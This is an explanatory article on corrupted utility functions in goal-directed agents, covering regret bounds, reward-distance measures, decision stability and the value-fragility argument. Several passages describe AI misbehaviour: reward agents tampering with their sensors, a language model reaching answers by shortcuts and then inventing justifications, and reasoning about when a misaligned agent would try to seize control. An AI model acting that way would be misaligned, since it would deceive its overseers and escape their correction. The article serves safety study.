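# Corrupted utility functions and the stability of goal-directed agents

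## How a goal-directed agent is built and where its objective can go wrong

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe people's preferences, and artificial intelligence researchers also use them to give machines goals. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Its utility function is corrupted if an error, such as a typing mistake, a sensor fault or a misread word, makes it differ from the one its designers wanted. The agent still maximises the corrupted function. Some corruptions change none of the agent's choices, while others make a useful agent harmful. Working out which errors have which effect is a problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Most of the mathematics comes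 from decision theory, the study of rational choice.

### Utility and expected utility

The theory needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to how good the consequences are, and a probability function, which assigns numbers to how likely things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists these as the theory's first two components.

An agent might look after a greenhouse of tomatoes on a night with a 30 per cent chance of frost. It can do nothing, lay cloth over the plants or run an oil heater. Its utility function gives one point for each per cent of the crop that survives, then subtracts 10 points for the heater's fuel or 5 for the work of laying cloth. In a frost, all the plants die if unprotected, 55 per cent survive under cloth, and all survive with the heater on.

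| Action | Utility if frost comes (probability 0.3) | Utility if it does not (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Lay cloth | 50 | 95 | 81.5 |
| Run the heater | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The figure for cloth is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 95 = 81.5. A maximiser runs the heater, even though doing nothing would turn out better on seven nights out of ten.

The classic argument for describing agents this way is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) restates for mathematicians new to the field. The theorem concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It assumes four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences never form a cycle. Small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse them. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the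 same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Any agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function u.

That function is unique only up to replacing u with au + b, where a is greater than zero. The greenhouse table would therefore describe the same agent if every utility were doubled or increased by 1,000. This will matter for measuring how large an error is.

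Levine also gives a reason to expect real agents to drift towards this pattern. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started but poorer, so competition may eliminate it. Levine sees the theory's assumption of unlimited computing power as its serious drawback.

### Four parts of an agent

Splitting the agent into four parts makes it easier to see where errors get in. The world model predicts what each action would lead to. The interpreter connects the terms of the objective ("crop", "fuel") to things in that model. The evaluator scores outcomes or plans, and the planner searches for plans that score well.

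Suppose that at nine in the evening the planner tests a plan to run the heater from one o'clock until six. The world model simulates the plan for a clear night and for a cloudy one. Its output consists of quantities in the model's own ontology, the set of objects and properties that make up the model: air temperature at each hour, the condition of leaf tissue at forty positions, and the oil level in a tank. None of these variables is labelled "tomatoes", so the interpreter identifies the forty tissue variables as "the crop" and the fall in the oil level as "fuel". The evaluator applies the rule, gets 90 for each kind of night and averages the two. The planner records the 90, does the same for cloth and for doing nothing, and then switches on the heater.

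The interpreter is easy to overlook because some settings barely need one. In chess, the programmers know the board in advance and can attach utilities to positions directly. The physical world is too complicated for that, as Hibbard (2011) observed in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent has to learn its model, so the designers cannot know beforehand which variables the model will contain. Hibbard's solution was to write the utility function in terms of specifications, such as a description or a set of photographs, which the agent later matches to structures in its learned model. One of his examples is a function that returns 1 "when John Smith is healthy" and 0 otherwise. The agent must first find John Smith in its model, and then his health. The match can fail, or it can change as the agent continues to learn.

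Engineers build systems roughly like this. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) describes one in which an actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model simulates their effects, and a critic assigns each sequence a cost, which is a utility with the sign reversed. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes its main distinction between the world model, which is descriptive, and the planner, which is normative. It warns that conflating them makes it harder to tell whether a failure came from wrong predictions, a wrong objective or poor search.

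Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found a case where that diagnosis was useful. The system had to steer through a simulated space of two rooms towards a goal, and it reached 94 per cent of nearby goals but only 26 per cent of distant ones. The fault lay in the objective, not in the world model's predictions, which might have been expected to get worse over time. The objective measured the distance between the model's internal codes for the imagined state and for the goal. That distance stopped growing at around 80 units of true separation and shrank beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could improve the score. When Singh replaced only the objective, without retraining the encoder or the predictor, success on distant goals rose to 98 per cent. This evidence comes from one small test environment. On another version of the system, whose predictions were less accurate,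 a similar learned objective reached only 34 per cent and a cruder one 70, because the less accurate model gave the learned objective imagined states unlike real ones. An objective that works well with one world model can therefore fail with another.

### The intended, the written and the computed utility

"The agent's utility function" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from switching between them. The intended utility is what the designers want the agent to pursue. The written utility is the rule they put down, in code or in words. The computed utility is the number the running machine produces for a given outcome. In the greenhouse, the grower intends a good harvest at a reasonable cost, along with many things nobody thought to mention. The written rule contains the numbers 100, 10 and 5. The computed utility also depends on what the interpreter classifies as "crop" and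 whether the evaluator calculates correctly.

The gap between intended and written utility varies greatly between tasks. In an example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a designer can state precisely which image tiles count as containing a traffic light. Many other intentions are hard to express in exact mathematical terms. Everitt and Hutter (2018) explain in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that this is partly because people do not fully know their own preferences, and partly because bugs, limited computing power and limited programming time stop them from expressing all the preferences they do know.

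Another difficulty is that the designers' utility concerns the state of the world, while the running agent has only its own actions and observations to go on. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) therefore treats the utility that an agent computes from its model as an approximation to an ideal function that would truly express the designers' intention.

U denotes the intended utility, and U′ denotes the utility function the agent actually pursues when it differs from U. For a maximiser of the kind described here, U′ is the computed utility, so even a line-by-line check that finds no mistake in the written rule does not rule out corruption.

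### Where corruption enters

The table sorts corruptions by where they get in. Each example changes one thing in the greenhouse and leaves the rest alone.

| Corruption | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing term | The written rule | The grower also cares about the bumblebees that pollinate the plants. The rule does not mention them, and the heater's fumes kill them. |
| Misweighted term | The written rule | A typing slip charges 20 points for fuel and not 10. The heater now scores 80, and the agent lays cloth. |
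| Random error | Individual scores | Noise raises the utility of "frost, plants under cloth" from 50 to 80. Cloth now averages 90.5 and beats the heater. |
| Reversed sign | The rule, or the code that applies it | A stray minus sign turns 70, 81.5 and 90 into −70, −81.5 and −90. The agent does nothing. |
| Wrong referent | The interpreter | The interpreter takes "crop" to mean anything green, and the agent heats a bay full of weeds. |
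| Error on some inputs | The evaluator | The scoring program is accurate for ordinary nights but gives 140 points to a plan that heats the greenhouse to 60 °C. |
| Later change | Any part, after the agent starts work | An electrical fault alters the stored fuel charge, or the agent rewrites its own code and drops a line. |

These kinds overlap. An electrical fault can reverse a sign, for instance, and then the case belongs in two rows.

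*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) classifies faulty objectives differently, into three types. In its road traffic examples, an objective that trades commuting time against acceleration at the wrong rate is misweighted. One that covers speeds only on highways, and so pushes congestion onto local streets, has the wrong scope, which corresponds to a missing term in the table above. The third type, ontological misspecification, uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. This is close to a wrong referent, except that the designers choose the substitute quantity, while in the greenhouse example the interpreter makes the mistake by itself.

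The last row differs somewhat from the others because the agent may start out with the right goal. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) similarly separate the problem of giving an advanced AI the right goals from the problem of making an agent that keeps pursuing the goals it has.

### Corrupted rewards and false beliefs

Two other faults can look like a corrupted utility function from the outside.

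One concerns reward. In reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and error, the agent receives a number from outside that grades how well it is doing. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent that maximises this number and an agent that maximises utility, and the formulas show the difference. Let B(s | a) be the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) its probability of receiving reward r in that state. Then the value of an action is

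- for the utility agent, the sum over states of B(s | a) × u(s);
- for the reward agent, the sum over states and rewards of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r.

The first formula omits the reward r, and the second omits u. In chess, a utility agent tries to reach a winning position on the board, while a reward agent tries to make its sensors report a win and may tamper with them if it is clever enough.

A corrupted reward signal is an error in r. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study agents that get higher or lower rewards than they should because of sensor errors and software bugs in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. If the grower marks the agent's work on a keypad each morning and the keypad sticks at ten, the reward signal is corrupt even though the utility function is unchanged.

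An agent's goal can also differ from the reward used to train it. Training uses the reward to adjust the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. Standard methods make this adjustment between actions, and the policy does not use the reward when choosing an action. The essay *Utility ≠ Reward* describes an imagined agent that learns to solve mazes in which the exit door is always red. When its designers move it to mazes with blue exits and red objects, it may head for the exit, blunder into walls, or go competently to the red object every time. In the last case, the agent has learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct throughout. Levine likewise notes that trained agents often do not adopt the reward function as their effective utility function, especially where conditions differ from those in training.

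The other fault is a false belief. In Levine's example, a pizza delivery drone has a map that labels a highway as the delivery address. Its goal is perfectly friendly, but it sets the pizza down in traffic. Suppose the greenhouse agent's world model puts the chance of frost at 5 per cent when it is really 30. Doing nothing now scores 95, cloth 92.75 and the heater 90, so the agent does nothing. It also did nothing when its utility function had the wrong sign, so a grower who finds the heater cold in the morning cannot tell from that alone whether to repair the world model or the utility function. More generally, Levine points out that without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world model with a goal.

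Errors in an agent's world model and errors in its utility can overlap. When an agent computes utility from its world model, as Hibbard proposed, an error in the model also becomes an error in the utility.

### How far real systems fit the picture

The four-part agent is an idealisation. Some systems lack these parts. A "model-free" learner, for example, estimates how much reward each available action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate, without an explicit world model or a search through plans. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge in their 2018 report that practical agents are rarely the perfect probabilistic reasoners their theory assumes. They study the ideal partly because they expect agents to approach it as those agents become more intelligent. Others doubt that advanced AI needs to be a goal-driven agent. Everitt, Lea and Hutter describe the view of Eric Drexler, a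 researcher on advanced technologies, that a collection of specialised tools could reach superhuman ability with no agent among them. They also give the reply that the incentives to turn such tools into agents may be too strong.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent competent enough at goals that take many steps must have learned one of the four parts, a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that an algorithm can recover the model from the agent's policy alone. The recovered model gets more accurate as the agent gets closer to optimal or handles longer chains of goals. The theorem does not show how a network stores that knowledge, or that a trained network keeps its objective in a separate place where an error could change the goal and nothing else.

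## What counts as a small change to a utility function

A small change to a utility function can do great harm or very little. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a note from the research group Dovetail, gives an example of each. Putting a minus sign in front of a correct description of human values changes about one bit, but the agent then works towards the worst outcome it can find. If a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function represents the values, a slight change in its parameters moves the best point only slightly. Dovetail thinks that some of the imperfect copies of human values that might end up in an AI system would lead to catastrophe and others to a good outcome, and that much of the work of telling them apart is mathematical.

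The minus sign barely changes the text of the utility function but greatly changes the scores it assigns, so we must first choose how to measure the size of a change. The standard measure of the harm is regret, the amount of intended utility U lost when the agent maximises the corrupted utility U′ instead of U.

### Errors that are small on every outcome

Suppose that U′ differs from U by at most ε on every outcome. Let x* be the outcome with the highest intended utility, and let x′ be the one the agent chooses because it has the highest corrupted utility. Then:

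1. U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε, because the error at x′ is at most ε.
2. U′(x′) ≥ U′(x*), because the agent chose x′.
3. U′(x*) ≥ U(x*) − ε, because the error at x* is at most ε.

Together, these inequalities give U(x′) ≥ U(x*) − 2ε, so regret is at most 2ε. Regret reaches 2ε only if the error lowers the best outcome's utility by ε and raises the chosen outcome's by ε. The proof also covers uncertain outcomes, since the average error cannot exceed the largest error. The bound holds for any number of outcomes, however skilled the planner is.

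In the greenhouse, running the heater had an expected utility of 90 and laying cloth had 81.5. The agent's choice therefore cannot change if the error in every cell of that table is below 4.25 points, half the difference. The typing slip that deducted 20 points for fuel put an error of 10 into both heater cells. With an error of that size, the agent could lose at most 20 points of expected utility, and it actually lost 8.5 by laying cloth.

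Doubling every utility in a table leaves the agent it describes unchanged, even though some entries change by 100 points. To compare U′ with U fairly, we therefore first rescale and shift U′ to bring it as close to U as possible, and then compare ε with the range of U. An error of 2 points is small on a scale of 100 but large on a scale of 3.

Many agents collect rewards over a long series of steps. The usual theory weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If each step's reward is wrong by at most ε, the value of any fixed policy is wrong by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ). This is part of a standard result called the simulation lemma, which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) restates. An agent that optimises in the slightly wrong problem can lose up to twice that amount, as *An Optimal Tightness Bound for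 the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains, so its regret is at most 2ε/(1−γ). The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the three-step proof.

With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 2. Rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 100 over the same horizon, so the loss is at most 2 per cent of the range, the same percentage as in a single decision.

Errors in the world model can change a policy's value much more than errors in the reward. The other part of the simulation lemma covers the predicted chances of moving from one state to another. If these are wrong by at most ε_P (the sum of the absolute errors over next states), the value of a policy can be off by γε_P·V_max/(2(1−γ)). V_max is itself the largest reward divided by 1−γ, so the horizon factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice. With γ = 0.99 again, an ε_P of 0.01, which misplaces half a per cent of the probability, can shift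 a policy's value by 49.5 out of 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison and calls the reward error "not severe".

These are worst cases. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) proves a less severe limit for agents judged on their long-run average reward. If the true transition probabilities may differ from the assumed ones by up to σ, the best average reward an agent can guarantee drops by at most σ times the "span", a measure of how much the starting state matters to later rewards. The span and the drop are both small when agents recover quickly from a bad position.

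A change to the utility function that causes little regret can still change behaviour a lot. If laying cloth and running the heater had equal utility, an error of any size could determine which one the agent chooses. More generally, Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that the best policy changes continuously with the reward as long as the best action stays unique, but can jump wherever several actions tie. If an agent picks at random among m tied actions, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them shifts (m−1)/m of the probability to that action, which is 90 per cent for ten tied actions. Entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, makes the probabilities change gradually, but the agent then sometimes takes a worse action.

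If the actions tie under U, the jump loses no utility. Xu's troubling examples are different. A language model that earns reward only for a correct final answer may get there by sound reasoning, or by a shortcut followed by an invented justification. Both earn the same reward, but the designers care which one the model uses. In such a case U′ was already far from U on the shortcuts, so a 2ε bound with a small ε never applied.

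### Errors that are small on average

Designers can rarely check every outcome. They can check a sample and estimate the average error, but that average gives no guarantee about how a maximiser will behave.

Suppose an agent chooses among a million outcomes, the best of which is worth 10. U′ is correct on all of them except one worthless outcome, which it scores at 100. The average error is 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001. The agent picks the worthless outcome because it has the highest score, and so loses the full 10 it could have gained. The largest error is 100, so the 2ε bound only limits the loss to 200, which is far more than the agent could lose here. A tester who draws 10,000 outcomes at random has about a 1 per cent chance of including the misscored one, and otherwise measures an error of zero.

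The average error in a utility function weights each outcome by how often the tester draws it. If one outcome in a million is bad but mistakenly gets the highest score, someone picking at random would hit it about once in a million tries, so the average error describes that person's risk fairly well. But an agent that seeks the highest score will go for that outcome, however rarely anyone would draw it. The chance of such a mistaken score depends on how the errors are distributed, above all on whether they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

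*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, by Leo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and a colleague at Dovetail, states this as theorems. People assign each state of the world a value between 0 and 1, and the agent ends up with its own value function. The team calls the agent's function catastrophic if enough optimisation drives the human value of the result to its minimum, regardless of the optimisation method or starting point.

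Suppose that, in a finite world, training guarantees only that the agent's utility function is right on all but some share of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong score can be enough to make the function catastrophic. The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People give 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to turning one or the other, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The agent agrees on the first three scores but gives the crash 1.0. States that people regard as perfect offer some protection. Because no score can exceed 1, a catastrophic function must also give each of these states a score below 1, which takes more mistakes.

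This protection does not extend to continuous worlds. The guarantee there is that, on a randomly drawn state, the function being tested has a high probability of matching the human value function within a set tolerance. Some catastrophic function meets this guarantee however small the tolerance and however high the required probability, as long as that probability is below 1. The proof constructs one by adding a spike to the human value function at its worst point, thin enough that a randomly drawn state will almost always fall outside it.

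These theorems prove that bad functions exist, not that training would produce one. The Dovetail team concedes that its spiked functions are unnatural. It also notes that requiring the largest error to be small would protect a maximiser from the most severe cases, but doubts that anyone could ensure this, because a change in one tiny region can alter the largest error completely. The difficulty of verifying this requirement is a strong reason to distrust test scores as proof of safety, though it leaves open how often real training errors look like spikes.

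### Distances that track the agent's choices

Ordinary distances also mislead because they depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with tiny values is close to its own negative, even though the negative reverses the ranking. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes every difference that cannot affect the ranking before measuring distance.

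One such difference is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Another harmless change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. STARC removes both kinds of difference, divides each reward function by its overall size, and measures the distance between the resulting functions. In the version used in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance of 0 means that two reward functions order policies the same way, and 1 means that the orders are opposite. Almost all pairs of reward functions are near 0.5, meaning they are roughly unrelated.

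Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that the corrupted reward ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that the switch loses at most C × d × (best − worst), where d is the STARC distance, C is a constant, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest values that any policy achieves under the true reward. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. An earlier measure, EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), also ignores shaping and scale and bounds the regret of optimal policies. But its bound grows with the overall size of the rewards rather than the range of values that policies can achieve, so it may be uninformative where rewards are large but choices make little difference. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small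 random environments, regret had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC and 0.856 with a comparable STARC distance.

The constant C depends on the environment and can be large. Suppose the true worths in the million-outcome example are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A STARC distance that uses squared differences is then about 0.017, which looks like near-perfect agreement, although the maximiser loses everything. The theorem still holds, with a C of nearly 60. A STARC distance that uses the largest single difference satisfies the same theorems, but it equals 1, the maximum, and so indicates the loss.

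### Smooth objectives with a single peak

Some errors are much less harmful than the 2ε bound allows. Let x be a list of quantities, each measured from its ideal value, and let U = −½xᵀHx. Utility falls in every direction away from the best point, x = 0, and the matrix H determines how sharply. Now add a term εb·x, which gives the agent a small bonus for moving in the direction b.

The corrupted utility peaks where its slope, −Hx + εb, is zero, so the agent moves to x′ = εH⁻¹b. This lowers U by ½ε²bᵀH⁻¹b. Since ε is squared, halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. The loss shrinks faster than the error because U is flat at its peak, where a short step lowers it very little.

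Suppose that the greenhouse agent controls temperature, with a curvature of 4 per degree squared, and humidity, with a curvature of 0.04 per percentage point squared. A stray bonus of 0.2 points per unit has different effects on the two:

| | Temperature | Humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of being 1 unit off | 2 | 0.02 |
| Shift caused by the bonus | 0.05 degrees | 5 percentage points |
| Cost of that shift | 0.005 | 0.5 |

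Being one unit off is a hundred times as costly for temperature. The same stray bonus is a hundred times as costly for humidity.

A toy model from discussions of fragile values uses the same matrix but seems to support the opposite conclusion. It approximates utility near the best state of the world with a quadratic and sorts the directions of change by curvature. If constraints let the world vary only in directions where utility hardly changes, every reachable state near the best one is nearly as good. If the world can vary in directions where utility drops sharply, utility is fragile to errors that move the agent's preferred state in those directions.

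The two accounts agree, but they hold different quantities fixed. In a direction with curvature λ, a displacement of d from the optimum lowers utility by ½λd², which grows with λ. A thermometer that reads two degrees low shifts the target by a fixed distance, so it does most damage where curvature is strong. If the error instead adds a slope of s to the utility function, as a mistaken bonus that adds the same slope everywhere would, the optimum moves by s/λ. The loss is then ½λ(s/λ)² = ½s²/λ, which is largest where curvature is weak.

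As λ approaches zero, the formula ½s²/λ grows without limit. This does not contradict the 2ε bound, because an added slope on an infinite line produces arbitrarily large errors. In a real greenhouse the quantity can move only a limited distance L in either direction. The loss is then largest when λ = s/L, where it equals ½sL. At lower curvatures the agent still moves to the limit, but the loss under U shrinks as λ falls. The largest losses therefore occur in directions the designers care about a little, but too weakly to offset the added slope.

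The quadratic formula depends on U having a single peak. If U has two peaks of nearly equal height, a slight tilt can move the agent from one to the other, and the formula no longer applies, although the 2ε bound still holds.

### Mistaken beliefs and stable decisions

A decision-maker who specifies a utility function and probabilities may get both slightly wrong. In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1978) describe a decision problem by a loss function V(θ, D) and an "opinion" H. V(θ, D) is the loss from decision D when an unknown quantity has the value θ, and H is a probability distribution over θ. A loss is a utility with the sign reversed, so smaller losses are better.

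Their definition of a stable problem compares what the decision-maker writes down with the truth:

- The written losses W₁, W₂, … and the true losses L₁, L₂, … both approach V uniformly, which means that the largest difference shrinks to zero.
- The written opinions G₁, G₂, … and the true opinions F₁, F₂, … both approach H weakly. Roughly, they come to agree with H on how likely θ is to fall in any given interval.
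- At each stage n, the decision-maker picks a decision Dₙ whose expected loss, according to Wₙ and Gₙ, is within ε of the lowest possible.
- The excess loss is the expected loss of Dₙ according to Lₙ and Fₙ, minus the lowest expected loss that any decision could achieve there.

The problem is strongly stable if the excess loss goes to zero as n grows and then ε shrinks, for every choice of sequences and decisions that fits the description. If only some particular choice of decisions achieves this, the problem is weakly stable.

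Kadane and Chuang first prove that a problem is strongly stable with errors in the loss function exactly when it is strongly stable without them. By the 2ε bound, a uniformly small error in the loss can add only a small excess, so any instability has to come from the beliefs.

Squared error on the whole real line fails the test, even when the loss function is written correctly. If the loss is (θ − D)², the best decision is the average of θ. Let the written opinion be H, with an average of 0, and let the true opinion be almost the same, but with probability 1/n on θ = n. As n grows, the probabilities the two opinions give to any fixed interval converge. But the possibility that θ = n always adds n × 1/n = 1 to the true average. The decision-maker chooses 0 when the best choice is 1, and the excess loss stays at 1 however large n becomes.

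A loss function passes for any opinion about θ if it is bounded and is continuous in θ to the same degree for every decision. Squared error passes when θ and the decision D must lie in a closed interval of finite length, because the loss from an unlikely value of θ is then limited.

Boundedness alone does not ensure that a small error causes only a small loss. Suppose that a grower loses 1 by covering the plants on a night that stays above 0 °C, or by leaving them open on any other night. The forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of exactly 0 °C, with 20 per cent clearly below and 20 per cent clearly above. If the grower believes the 60 per cent belongs slightly below zero but it actually belongs slightly above, the grower covers the plants and is wrong with probability 0.8, whereas leaving them open would have been wrong with probability 0.2. The excess expected loss is 0.6, however small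 the difference in temperature.

An unbounded loss can also pass. For the absolute error |θ − D|, the best decision is the median. Giving a stray value a probability of one in a thousand barely moves the median, wherever that value lies. Kadane and Chuang prove that a lopsided version, which penalizes underestimates more per unit than overestimates or the reverse, also passes. A loss passes if it grows at least in proportion to the error in both directions and its growth rate stays below some fixed limit. If the loss equals the size of the error for an underestimate but never exceeds 1 for an overestimate, it stops growing on one side, and a remote possibility can again make the original decision worse than the best one by at least 1.

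Kadane and Srinivasan (1996) made the condition more exact in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*. They consider decision-makers who have seen data, and assume that the evidence against extreme values of θ outweighs the loss from ignoring them. Using a theorem of Salinetti, they show that in a version of the test where only the true opinion varies, a problem is stable exactly when nearly optimal decisions always remain within some bounded range. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, stress that the harm from a wrong model depends on its use. A statistician who fits a bell curve to data from a lopsided distribution may still estimate the average well from a large sample, but badly misjudge the chance that a value falls in a given interval.

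Checking an expected-utility maximiser's utility function to within ε does not guarantee that the remaining error is harmless. If the stakes can grow without limit, a tiny error about a remote possibility can do as much harm as a large error about an ordinary event.

### Distance in bits

Counting altered characters or bits is the easiest way to measure a change to a utility function, and the least informative. Suppose the greenhouse's fuel charge of 10 is stored in memory as the eight bits 00001010. Flipping the last bit makes the charge 11, so the heater scores 89 and the agent still runs it. Flipping the first bit makes the charge 138, so the heater scores −38 and the agent lays cloth instead. Flipping the bit that stores the sign of the whole objective reverses every preference. Yet a programmer can rename every variable and double every score, which changes much of the file, without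 affecting the agent's choices.

Description length is a more careful version of the same idea. It is the number of bits in the shortest instruction that would turn U into U′. "Reverse every score" is a very short instruction. The error in the million-outcome example also has a short description, since picking out one outcome from a million takes about 20 bits, plus a few for its new score. If noise instead adds or subtracts 0.01 at random on each of the million outcomes, describing the change takes about a million bits. Regret is then at most 0.02, so the error with the longest description is the least harmful of the three.

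The Dovetail paper *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* considers using description length to judge which errors are likely, on the assumption that simple mistakes are more common than complicated ones. The difficulty is that description length depends on the programming language (formally, on the choice of a universal Turing machine), and that choice can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes. The paper suggests choosing a language in which short descriptions correspond to what a real learning algorithm tends to learn.

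The table lists what a small value of each measure guarantees when an agent maximises U′.

| Measure of the change | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error on any outcome, ε | Regret of at most 2ε, or 2ε/(1−γ) with discounted rewards | Hard to verify; the chosen action can still jump |
| Average error over outcomes | None | One high score on a bad outcome is enough |
| Share of outcomes with a wrong score | None in continuous worlds; in finite ones, some protection if people regard several states as perfect | As for average error |
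| Size ε of a term added to a quadratic utility | Loss of ½ε²bᵀH⁻¹b | Large where curvature is weak; needs a single peak |
| EPIC distance | A limit on the regret of optimal policies, in proportion to the size of the rewards | Says little where choices barely affect the total |
| STARC distance | Upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, in proportion to the achievable range | The constants depend on the environment and can be large |
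| Largest error in the loss, with weakly close beliefs | Excess loss tends to zero if the problem is strongly stable | Fails for squared error on the real line |
| Bits changed, or description length | None | One bit can reverse every preference |

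## Objectives that leave out or misweigh something

If an agent's utility function omits a term, the agent's regret is at most the amount by which that term can vary. Suppose the omitted term always lies between 0 and w. Adding w/2 to every score in U′ changes none of the agent's choices and makes the largest error at most w/2, so regret is at most w by the 2ε bound.

The greenhouse rule leaves out the bumblebees, which die from the heater's fumes. Under that rule, the heater scores 8.5 points higher than the cloth. If the grower values the bees at 6 points, the heater is still the right choice and the grower loses nothing from the omission. If the grower values them at 12 points, choosing the heater results in a loss of 3.5 points, and at 60 points the loss is 51.5.

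The loss from a wrong weight has a similar limit. If a quantity can vary by R and its weight is off by δ, the loss is at most δR, which is 10 points for the typo in the fuel charge.

Leaving a term out of an objective is disastrous only if that term can vary about as much as everything else the designers care about. Much of the debate about giving human values to machines is about whether those values contain such terms, and whether a capable agent would push them to their worst levels.

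### The fragility argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, claims in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will hold almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. Metamorals are his term for the standards by which people revise their morals.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, the human wish not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values except this one. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend, but does not care whether it has really done either. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible. He thinks several different omissions would be fatal, but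 not every omission.

The case for worrying about AI on these grounds needs four premises:

1. Some parts of human value are essential, so that losing any one of them makes the rest nearly worthless.
2. An agent that lacks an essential part will not acquire it later.
3. The agent's goals determine what the future contains, and nobody is able to correct them.
4. People who try to give an agent human values are likely to miss an essential part.

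The essay does not argue for the last of these, but a prediction about AI cannot do without it.

A universe that repeats one blissful experience is poor but not obviously worthless. If each repetition has some value and variety adds more, then losing boredom removes only the value that variety would have added. The example supports the premise that some parts of value are essential only if variety multiplies the value of everything else, so that zero variety makes the total value zero.

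Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence whose goals leave out boredom would not come to see endless repetition as pointless, because pointlessness is a human judgement and an agent without that judgement has no reason to adopt it. Others argue that boredom is useful for nearly any goal, since an agent that never tries anything new gets stuck. He answers that a maximiser explores only as much as its goal requires. For example, an agent that will choose among ten activities a million times, and needs to try each one 100 times to compare them, spends 1,000 choices exploring and the other 999,000 on the best one.

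Critics have a point that in a changing world, exploration stays useful in science and engineering for much longer than that. But exploration varies an agent's methods, and the results can still be monotonous. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might keep inventing new ways to make them.

Fragility is how sensitive the value of the future is to a change in an agent's goals, and it depends on what happens after the change. An expected-utility maximiser that starts with a flawed utility function keeps pursuing it. If the flaw enters the training of a system that is still learning what people want, later training may remove it. The outcome would also differ if society could retrain its machines, or if the agent did not search for the best possible plan. People who agree about human values can therefore disagree about fragility because they have different agents in mind.

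How good a future the agent would create is also a separate question from whether it would seize control. An agent with excellent values might still take over if that were easy and improved the future by 1 per cent, and an agent with terrible values might not try if it expected to fail and be shut down. Fragility does affect whether the agent with terrible values would try, because it can apply in both directions. If people would find the agent's ideal future worthless, the agent may find theirs worthless too, and then it has more to gain from a risky attempt than an agent that would be fairly content with a future run by people.

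In Yudkowsky's examples, one whole component is missing, a mistake a person might make when writing out a list of values. Systems that learn from data tend to make different mistakes. For example, a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image models trained on photographs rarely leave out noses. A system that learned human values from examples might similarly learn all of them with slight inaccuracies, and the future it chose might be wonderful even if it was not the best possible.

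Defenders of the argument reply that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a network, they often get noise and strange fine patterns that no person would recognise. People may also fail to recognise a bad plan for the world, even though nearly everyone can spot a badly generated face.

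The analogy with faces weakens the premise that designers will leave out an essential component, but it is much less reassuring about a maximiser, for which accuracy on typical cases guarantees nothing.

### A model with limited resources

The examples so far assume that an agent would let a neglected value fall. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives this result from competition for resources.

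In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. People's utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the agent reaches the limit, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

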